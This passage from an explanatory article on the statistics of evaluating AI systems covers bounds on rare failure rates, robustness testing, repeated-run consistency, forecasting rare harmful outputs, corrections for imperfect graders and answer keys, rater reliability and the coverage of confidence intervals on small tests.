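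At those lower rates, it takes about 4,600 prompts to make a clean result ten times as likely from the acceptable system as from the unacceptable one. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean result cannot be even twice as likely from the acceptable system for harms rarer than about 14 in a million. Kaur concludes that claims about such harms need evidence other than a larger benchmark.

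### Failures that the check misses

The rule of three assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If the check catches only a share s of them, the evaluator sees failures at a rate of s × q. The rule limits that visible rate, so the bound on the true rate is:

q ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If the check catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 100 cases with no detected failures doubles from 3% to 6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 6,000 such cases instead of 3,000.

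The share s is an estimate. An evaluator might run the check on 20 known failures and find that it catches ten. The Wilson interval for that result is 30% to 70%. If the true share is 30%, 100 clean cases are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%.

The formula also assumes that the check is equally likely to miss any failure. A check that looks only for English keywords may catch most harmful answers in English and none in other languages. A clean result then sets no limit on how common harmful answers are in other languages, however many cases are run. Improving the check can therefore help more than adding cases. Kaur likewise argues that, with a fixed number of prompts, more sensitive detection is the only way for a benchmark to find rare harms.

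### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" can mean that a system's average accuracy stays high when its inputs change at random, that it answers correctly every time someone repeats a task, or that it withstands someone searching for a failure. These claims need different evidence, and a system can meet one standard without meeting the others. A chatbot might handle 99.9% of randomly reworded requests correctly and still fail every time a request contains one particular phrase.

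### Random changes to the input

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how random changes to school mathematics problems affect models' performance. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in the blanks at random to make 50 variants of each problem. They arranged the 5,000 variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every problem, and tested 25 models.

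Scores differed noticeably between sets, with a gap between the best and worst set of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the variants than on the original problems, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning.

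*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reanalysed the results and found that chance could explain much of the variation in scores. Phi-3.5-mini got about 82% of the variants right. At that accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 independent sets would typically differ by about 17 points. The observed gap of 15 points is therefore unsurprising. It is probably a little below 17 because every set used the same 100 templates, so the mix of hard and easy problems hardly changed.

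The reanalysis also used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's score on the originals with its score on the variants. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Taken together, models from different families gave weak evidence of a general decline. However, all 25 models did significantly worse when the questions included irrelevant clauses.

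Even a real decline could come from harder arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, the original problem has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. The post estimates that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting that template's arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's overall decline was 5.9 points, so arithmetic errors could account for much of it if other templates' variants increase the numbers similarly.

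Fisher's test assumes that the 5,000 answers are independent. The post acknowledges that they are not, because the 50 variants of each problem form a cluster. If results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers give about as much precision as 196 independent ones, and adding more variants of each problem could not raise that above 200.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 openly available models using a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. They estimated the uncertainty by redrawing whole templates, rather than individual questions, at random 2,000 times. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when tested one at a time. The researchers also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and after they adjusted for this, the change was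 no longer significant for four of the eight.

The 12 non-significant results don't show that those models handled the variants as well as the originals, because each model answered only 100 original problems. If a model's accuracy is 85% and half of the variance in its results comes from differences between templates, the smallest decline the comparison can detect with 80% power is about 7 points.

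### Consistency over repeated runs

If a system has a 99% chance of success on each run and its failures are independent, its chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of 100 successes in a row, it needs a failure rate of about 0.1% per run. By the rule of three, confirming a failure rate that low takes roughly 2,800 runs without a failure.

A 99% average can also come from a system that always solves 99 of 100 tasks and always fails the last one. Repeating any one of these tasks would give the same result every time. To tell this system from one that fails at random 1% of the time, an evaluator has to run the same tasks repeatedly.

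*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind benchmark, released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of one original prompt and three variants with small changes, for example to names or layout. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

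Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each prompt in a family four times. They calculate it from the six runs. If c of the six answers to a prompt were right, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is:

(ways to pick 4 from c) / (ways to pick 4 from 6)

A prompt's score is 1 with six right answers and 5/15 with five, so a single failure cuts it to one third. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, and the model's score is the average over all families.

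| Model | Right on a single run | Right on all 4 runs of a prompt | Right on all 16 runs of a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% (± 4.3) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% (± 6.4) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% (± 7.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% (± 7.6) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% (± 6.0) |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been scattered at random over its runs, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was far less consistent, and would solve 83.6% of prompts at least once in four runs but only 52.6% all four times. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from prompts that a model failed in all six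 runs, and half from prompts it failed in only some runs.

Each model answered 3,264 times, but the margins of error are several points wide because they depend mainly on the number of families, which is 136. Most models would solve at least one prompt in every family and so score 100%. For that score, Kelly and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which runs from 97.3% to 100%.

The researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one of a panel of models fail, so the scores are not failure rates for everyday questions. Of the 18 models they scored, 16 came out after prompt collection had ended. This makes the selection fairer to those 16, but the prompts are still not a random sample of easy tasks.

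A strict score also magnifies mistakes in the reference answers and the grading. The researchers began with 315 families. They dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people solved the original prompt, and another 115 after a quality review that looked for ambiguous prompts, wrong answers and grading problems. A language model graded the responses, and a second model reviewed a sample of those marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of the wrong marks as questionable, equivalent to roughly 0.3% of all responses. If a grader wrongly rejected 0.3% of answers at random, a perfect model would fail about 5% of the families. The review didn't cover responses marked right, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

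Daily repetition can also show whether a chatbot's answers change over time. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the 22 questions in the charity's first report, that schedule gives about 1,500 answers per chatbot, but the sample size for claims about other questions is still 22.

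### Resistance to a search for failures

Passing random tests is poor evidence that a system can resist attack, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If one phrase in a billion makes a system fail, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it by using the result of each attempt to adjust the next.

Evaluators therefore run searches of their own. Robust accuracy is the share of items that the system gets right under every change the evaluator allows. A search can show that the system isn't robust on an item by finding a change that makes it fail, but if the search finds none, such a change may still exist. Suppose a search breaks 20 of 100 items. Robust accuracy on those items is then at most 80%, and a stronger search could only lower that figure. Adding items gives a more precise estimate of how often this search succeeds, but it doesn't reveal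 what the search missed. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proving that no allowed change causes a failure, or checking every allowed change.

Many tests of image classifiers have overstated robustness because their attacks were too weak, even though the tests often used plenty of images. Small changes to an image, often too slight for people to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Many researchers published defences and reported that known attacks had failed against them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke a number of these defences with attacks designed for them. In 2020, a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack lowered the reported robustness of many more.

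To interpret a search that finds nothing, evaluators need to know how often the same search succeeds against both unsafe and acceptable systems. Kaur gives an invented example in which a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so finding nothing is nine times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one. If unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if the search succeeded against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable system.

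### Forecasting failures in deployment

A developer may test 1,000 queries before releasing a system that will receive millions. If the test finds no failures, there could still be up to 3,000 failures per million queries under the rule of three. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from the same queries in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each query's chance of producing a failure, rather than recording only whether it produced one. A query that looks harmless in one run may have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure, and other queries may have a higher chance.

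The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Let pₙ be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what the riskiest of n queries should reach. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, this probability follows a power law on a logarithmic scale:

−ln pₙ = C / nᵏ

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger values of n. Suppose the formula gives a failure probability p of 0.03% for the riskiest query in 100 and 1.8% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in n, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 14%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 37%.

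Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, gives this assumption some support. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution takes one of three standard forms. The method assumes one of them, the Gumbel form, for a transformed version of the failure probabilities, but a small test can't establish that the rest of the tail follows that form.

Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits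 a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power-law method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of responses, but a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. 75% of the time, the forecasts were right about whether any query would succeed in more than half of its runs.

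Small risks across many queries can add up to a large one, so forecasting only the riskiest query isn't enough. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

Because the method fits its curve to only ten queries, a different test sample can change the forecast considerably. The sample may also include none of the queries that cause the worst failures. For instance, the risks of ordinary queries can't be used to predict a failure triggered by a hidden phrase. The checks covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, but real systems can receive billions of queries. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas an attacker who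 learns from each refusal will soon send queries unlike any in the test.

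## Measurement theory: what wrong keys and imperfect graders do to a score

Errors in the answer key or in grading can bias a score no matter how many items the test has, and simple algebra gives the size of the bias.

### Errors in the answer key

Suppose 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong. A system answers 90% of the items correctly, does equally well on the items with wrong keys, and never gives the wrong answer that a key lists. It earns marks only for right answers to items with right keys, so it scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Of the 19 percentage points it loses, 9 are for right answers marked wrong. Even a system that answered every item correctly would score only 90%.

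That share grows as systems improve. If a system is right 99% of the time, 9.9 of the 10.9 percentage points recorded as failure are right answers. A researcher who reads the failures to find the system's weaknesses would mostly find the benchmark's mistakes. Audits of real benchmarks have found error rates both below and above 10%.

Wrong keys also shrink the gaps between systems. If 10% of the keys are wrong, true accuracies of 80% and 85% become recorded scores of 72% and 76.5%. Detecting this gap with 80% power then takes almost 1,500 separate items per system, compared with about 900 when all the keys are right.

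In a multiple-choice test, a wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong key by luck. If T is the true accuracy, e the share of wrong keys and k the number of options, and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, then:

recorded score = T(1 − e) + (1 − T) × e / (k − 1)

The system that is right 90% of the time now scores 81.3% with four options and 82% with two. A system that guesses at random among four options scores 25% whether or not the keys are right. Wrong keys therefore mainly lower the scores of strong systems.

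A system that has memorised the key gains from the key's errors. Suppose 90% of the test's listed answers are right, and a system saw half of the items during training. It repeats the listed answers on that half and is right on 90% of the other items. Its true accuracy is 90% on both halves, but it scores 100% on the half it memorised and 81% on the other, or 90.5% overall. An equally accurate system that had never seen the test would score 81%. A score clearly above the ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, although a system that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key could also score that high.

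### False accepts and false rejects

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-reject rate, b, is the share of right answers that it marks wrong. Its false-accept rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Automatic tests for programs can make both, by rejecting correct programs and by passing faulty ones. If T is the true accuracy and R the recorded score in the long run:

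R = T(1 − b) + (1 − T)a = a + (1 − a − b)T

The recorded score is a straight-line function of the true score. A system that is always wrong scores a, and one that is always right scores 1 − b. The slope, 1 − a − b, is called Youden's index, and the recorded gap between two systems is their true gap multiplied by this slope. Wrong keys are a special case, and the first example above has b = 10% and a = 0.

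The same grader can raise one system's score and lower another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. This grader raises every score below 75% and lowers every score above it. A true score of 50% becomes 60% and a true score of 90% becomes 84%, so a 40-point gap between two systems shrinks to 24 points.

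Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

T = (R − a) / (1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a system scores 60% under a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, its true score is T = (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 65%.

With these error rates, long-run scores must lie between 5% and 90%. A recorded 93% would correct to 103.5%, so either chance raised the score or the error rates are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction also needs a grader that does better than chance. If a grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the slope is zero and the recorded score carries no information about accuracy.

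### How a grader can reverse a ranking

If a grader has the same error rates for every system, the recorded gaps between systems shrink but their order stays the same. The order can change when the rates differ. Suppose one system answers 70% of cases correctly and the grader rejects 5% of its correct answers. A second system answers 73% correctly, but the grader rejects 12% of its correct answers because they are formatted unusually. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, the first system scores 66.5% and the second 64.2%.

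Adding more items makes the wrong order look more certain. The worse system comes out ahead about 68% of the time with 200 separate items per system and about 93% of the time with 2,000. With 20,000, it almost always leads by a statistically significant margin.

Correcting each score with that system's own error rate restores 70% and 73%. Correcting both with the average rate of 8.5% gives 72.7% and 70.2%, which leaves the systems in the wrong order and slightly further apart than their uncorrected scores. Measuring separate rates takes a lot of human checking, though. People would have to check about 245 right answers from each system just to detect the difference between 5% and 12% with 80% power.

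*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two smaller models' answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions. By the benchmark's answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. They could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with Youden's indices of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

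A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 and 22 points. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals then ran from more than 60 points behind to more than 30 ahead. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the graders' error rates did not differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen significant leads of 9 and 6 points. Fiedler concludes that a test for unequal grading can provide a reason not to share error rates but can't show that sharing them is safe.

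### When checking beats adding items

Bias is the long-run difference between the recorded score and the true accuracy. The typical total error combines it with the standard error:

total error = √( bias² + standard error² )

At 80% accuracy, the standard error on a test of n items is 40/√n points, which is 2 points at 400 items. A 2-point bias therefore adds as much error as chance does on a 400-item test, and more than chance does on any larger test. The two are equal at 1,600 items for a 1-point bias and at 100 items for a 4-point bias.

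With 400 items and a 2-point bias, the total error is 2.8 points. Either quadrupling the test to 1,600 items or halving the bias lowers it to 2.2 points. With the bias unchanged, however, adding items makes the confidence interval less likely to contain the true accuracy. A nominal 95% interval contains it about 83% of the time at 400 items, 48% at 1,600 and almost never at 10,000.

The best use of an expert's time depends on how long each task takes. If writing an item takes four times as long as checking one, the expert could write 100 new items in the time it takes to check all 400 existing ones. Adding the new items would lower the total error from 2.8 points to 2.7 if they have the same flaws as the old ones, while checking would lower it to 2.0 if it removes the bias.

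Checking only the answers marked wrong saves time and finds every false reject, but it misses every false accept. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80%, and its grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. These errors cancel, so the system scores 80%. Reviewing only the failures would raise the score to 84%.

The bias in a comparison of two systems is the difference between the biases in their scores. If the grader treats both systems alike, its mistakes mostly cancel, and adding items remains worthwhile up to a larger test size.

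### Calibrating a language model as a grader

When a language model grades the responses, evaluators estimate its error rates by having people check a sample of its decisions. Suppose people check m₁ responses that turn out to be right and m₀ that turn out to be wrong. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy:

variance of T = ( R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + T² × b(1 − b)/m₁ ) / (1 − a − b)²

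Adding test items shrinks the first term but not the other two, which depend only on the checked sample. In the example where correction raised a recorded 60% to 65%, a test of 1,000 items gives the recorded score a margin of 3 points under the simple formula. If the error rates were estimated from 100 right and 100 wrong responses, the corrected score has a margin of 6 points, and even unlimited test items would lower that only to 4.8.

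In an example from Lee and colleagues, the weaker grader accepts 30% of wrong answers, and about 200 checked responses bring the width of the 95% interval below ten points. This case is favourable because the recorded score is also 30%, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. By the same formula, a recorded score of 50% would need about 880 checked responses for that width if they were split equally between right and wrong answers, or about 700 with the best split, which checks more wrong answers than right ones.

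With so much checking, people might do better to grade a sample of the test directly and ignore the model. Lee and colleagues show that if the model is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, calibrating it with human labels can beat direct grading only when that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, calibration is better when the true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven model graders they tested was good enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

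The correction also assumes that the error rates in the checked sample apply to the rest of the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from two reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 checked pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The rate for similar pairs is itself uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 77% to 93%. None of the checked pairs came from two human reviewers, and the study calls its assumption that the rates also hold for such pairs plausible but untested.

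No correction can recover failures from a grader that reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied chat agents that carry out transactions for customers, using a model grader that caught about one in five kinds of failure. On one batch, the grader reported a failure rate of 0%. If the grader never raises false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen formula also gives zero, however many failures the grader misses. Putting a limit on the true rate requires measuring how often the grader misses individual failures. The one-in-five figure doesn't measure this, because it counts kinds of failure rather than single turns in a conversation.

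### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a few human labels with many model grades. The method measures how far the model's average grade is from the human average on a sample that both have graded, then shifts the model's overall score by that amount, without estimating two error rates.

Suppose a model grades 1,000 responses and accepts 70%. Of another 100 responses chosen at random, people accept 60 and the model accepts 68. The model's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. If their grades differ on 14 of the 100, the margin of error is about 7.7 points. The 100 human labels alone would give 60% with a margin of 9.6 points.

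A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem with a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × ( model average on the other responses − model average on the human-checked ones )

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. The data determine the λ that gives the smallest variance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased.

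Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the model's grades are worth in human labels. If people check L of N responses and ρ is the correlation between human and model grades:

effective number of human labels = L / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − L/N) )

In the example, ρ² is about 0.5, so the 100 human labels combined with the model's grades give about as much precision as 184 human labels alone. Unlimited model grades would raise that only to 200. Once the model has graded a few times as many responses as people have, further gains in precision have to come from more human labels or a better grader.

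The guarantee assumes that the human labels are right and that the checked responses are a random sample of those in the test, but it assumes nothing about how the model makes its mistakes. Responses that people labelled for an earlier project may not be such a sample. Suppose a test's true accuracy is 50%. The grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones would record 60%. If the human-checked responses come from an easier set with 75% accuracy, the grader's two kinds of error cancel in that set, so the adjustment is zero and the estimate stays at 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would return 50% if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

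Evaluators who can check a random sample of each system's responses usually do better with prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it was the only correction that put Gemma 3 ahead, although it gave a lead of 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

### High agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often report that a model grader agrees well with people, then run ordinary significance tests on its grades. Arawjo simulated this while developing evalstats, a free program for analysing small evaluations. For ratings on a five-point scale, the tests produced the most false positives when the standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call almost perfect. For right-or-wrong grades, higher agreement reduced false positives. But with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, the false-positive rate could still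 be about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

A likely reason is that a grader can follow human ratings closely and still slightly favour one group. Close agreement means little random noise, so even a small, steady preference is statistically significant.

Arawjo demonstrates the danger with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores for every essay showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models graded the same essays, and their average grade agreed substantially with the raters' scores (weighted kappa = 0.66). Yet a test on the models' grades showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Correcting the models' grades with prediction-powered inference, using 30 human-scored essays per topic, gave p = 0.31. In 300 repetitions with different random sets of 30, the corrected test showed a significant difference 5% of the time,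 the expected rate when there is no real difference.

The bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated comparison, one version of a writing assistant was truly 1.5 points better than the other on a 25-point scale, but it wrote shorter texts, and the grader was biased toward long ones. The grader scored it 0.08 points below the other version. The correction, using 15 human scores per version, put it 1.43 points ahead.

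Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. The squared correlation between human and model grades should be at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the model's grades add almost nothing. These minimums keep false positives near the stated rate, but they don't make an evaluation precise. At a squared correlation of 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 model grades give about as much precision as 47 human labels alone, which at 50% accuracy means a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

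When a small sample shows perfect agreement, the correction treats the model as perfect, but by the rule of three, 30 agreements in a row are compatible with disagreement on up to 10% of responses. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements per condition, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

### A limit that more items cannot remove

A grader may like one system's style and give it an extra half point on every item. Averaging over more items doesn't remove that half point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used about 350,000 grades to measure how much such preferences limit a benchmark. The study tested 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on items from three public benchmarks and one new set. Nine language models graded the responses from 0 to 5, three times each.

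Anand splits the variation in grades into parts. Let σ²ₛ be the variance between the systems' real average scores, and σ²ₛⱼ the variance that comes from particular graders favouring particular systems. Reliability is the share of the variance in the systems' measured scores that reflects real differences between them, and researchers conventionally ask for 0.8. With one grader and unlimited items, it can't exceed:

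σ²ₛ / ( σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ )

This limit doesn't depend on the number of items. Averaging scores from several graders divides σ²ₛⱼ by the number of graders. The table gives the limit for one grader and the number of graders needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items, each graded three times.

| Items from | Limit, six current graders | Graders needed | Limit, all nine graders | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
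| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Anand's own set | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

The nine models include an outdated one and a deliberately weak one, so the six current models are the fairer guide. With those six, a single grader is good enough on three of the four sets. On the fourth, MT-Bench, the limit for one grader is 0.798, just short of the target, so adding more items can't close the gap.

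How graders are asked to judge matters more than the number of graders. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions, the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched items. Asking which of two responses is better raised the limit to 0.99, so one grader was enough. This test was smaller, with 11 systems and four graders in the final analysis, but the lower end of the limit's 95% interval was still 0.93.

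When graders compare two responses, the order of the responses can also bias the result. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Evaluators can cancel this bias by running every comparison in both orders, but they still need enough items. With 500 items and one grader, two systems' win rates must differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

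Reliability only shows that graders would reproduce each other's scores, and they can do that even if they all make the same mistake. On SummEval, a set of summaries that experts had rated, going from 10 items and one grader to 50 items and nine graders raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the correlation with the experts' ranking only from 0.60 to 0.71. The graders identified the experts' top three systems only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

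### Replacing a human rater

For many tasks, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, people's judgments define the right label. Raters disagree, so a model can't be expected to match all of them. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) therefore ask in *ALTRA-TEST* whether a model can replace one rater without making the panel less consistent.

Their test draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and compares agreement within the all-human panel to agreement within the panel that includes the model. It repeats this hundreds of times and passes the model if it can rule out, at the 5% level, that the replacement raises disagreement by more than a tenth. Unlike two earlier tests of this kind, it allows the raters to differ from item to item.

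In simulations with 100 items whose right labels were known, the test passed 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human raters. With 200 items, it passed 98% of them. It passed fewer than 5% of the models that were less accurate than the raters. Each item needs at least three human labels, so 100 items need at least 300.

Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Models that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111. One dataset of small images had independent correct answers, and human raters matched 94% of them. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

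A pass means little if the raters hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters.

### When people disagree

If each item has one right label and raters sometimes miss it, extra raters help to find it. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, when two single ratings have a correlation of ρ:

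reliability = kρ / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

*PainterBench* (2026), which has people rate language models' drawings, uses this formula to choose the number of raters. In an earlier collection of drawings, single ratings of creativity correlated at 0.39, so the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. The benchmark's target for its own drawings is at least 0.75, which, after allowing for uncertainty in the correlation, requires 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and 8 for how recognisable the subject is.

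On some questions, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. If 60% of people find a post offensive and 40% don't, neither label is the ground truth. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole distribution of responses as the ground truth, so a system is right to the extent that its answers match that distribution.

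A few ratings give a poor estimate of how opinion is divided. If 60% of people find a post offensive, the majority of five randomly chosen raters would still call it inoffensive about 32% of the time. The standard error of the estimated share who find it offensive is 22 percentage points with five raters, 15 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

Homan and colleagues fitted simulations to real ratings, including 107,620 comments each rated for toxicity by five people. They compared a simulated model that matched the human distribution with a slightly worse one, varying the number of items and ratings. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few to detect the difference reliably. With a fixed total number of ratings, fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could work better than many items with a few ratings each. An earlier related study, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*,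 found that comparing more similar models takes more raters.

The rule that new items are worth more than repeated runs still applies to averages of right-or-wrong scores, where errors on different items tend to cancel. But one of Homan and colleagues' measures is the average distance between a model's rating and the human average on each item. Noise in the human average usually makes that distance larger for a good model, and distances can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel however many items the test has.

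## Simulation and resampling experiments on small test sets

The standard formulas for margins of error rely on approximations, which researchers can check by experiment. In a simulation, the researcher chooses a system's true accuracy, simulates the results of many tests, and calculates an interval from each one. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true accuracy. If 95% intervals have only 85% coverage, they miss the true accuracy three times as often as they should. Resampling starts from real results. The researcher treats the score on a large benchmark as the truth, draws small random subsets of its items, and measures how far their scores are from the full benchmark's score.

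### Coverage in simulated tests

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 tests in total. Repeating the procedure five times changed the coverage figures by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. In an exact calculation for the same setup, coverage falls to about 87% with 30 items, 77% with ten and 50% with three.

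Perfect scores and zeros cause much of this shortfall, because the textbook interval then has no width and almost always misses the true accuracy. If all true accuracies are equally likely, a test of n items produces one of these two scores with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 50% for three items, 18% for ten, 6% for 30 and 2% for 100.

The bootstrap, a common alternative to the formula, also did badly. It redraws the test's items at random, with repeats, thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. If a system gets all 20 items right, its score on every redrawn test is also perfect, so this interval has no width either.

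The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both stayed close to the stated coverage at every size. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally plausible, then updates on the results. After S right answers to n items, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta(S + 1, n − S + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For 17 right answers out of 20, it runs from 64% to 95%, the same as the Wilson interval when rounded to the nearest percentage point. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

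This simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method starts from, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true accuracies bunched around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but this problem faded as the number of items grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the textbook intervals.

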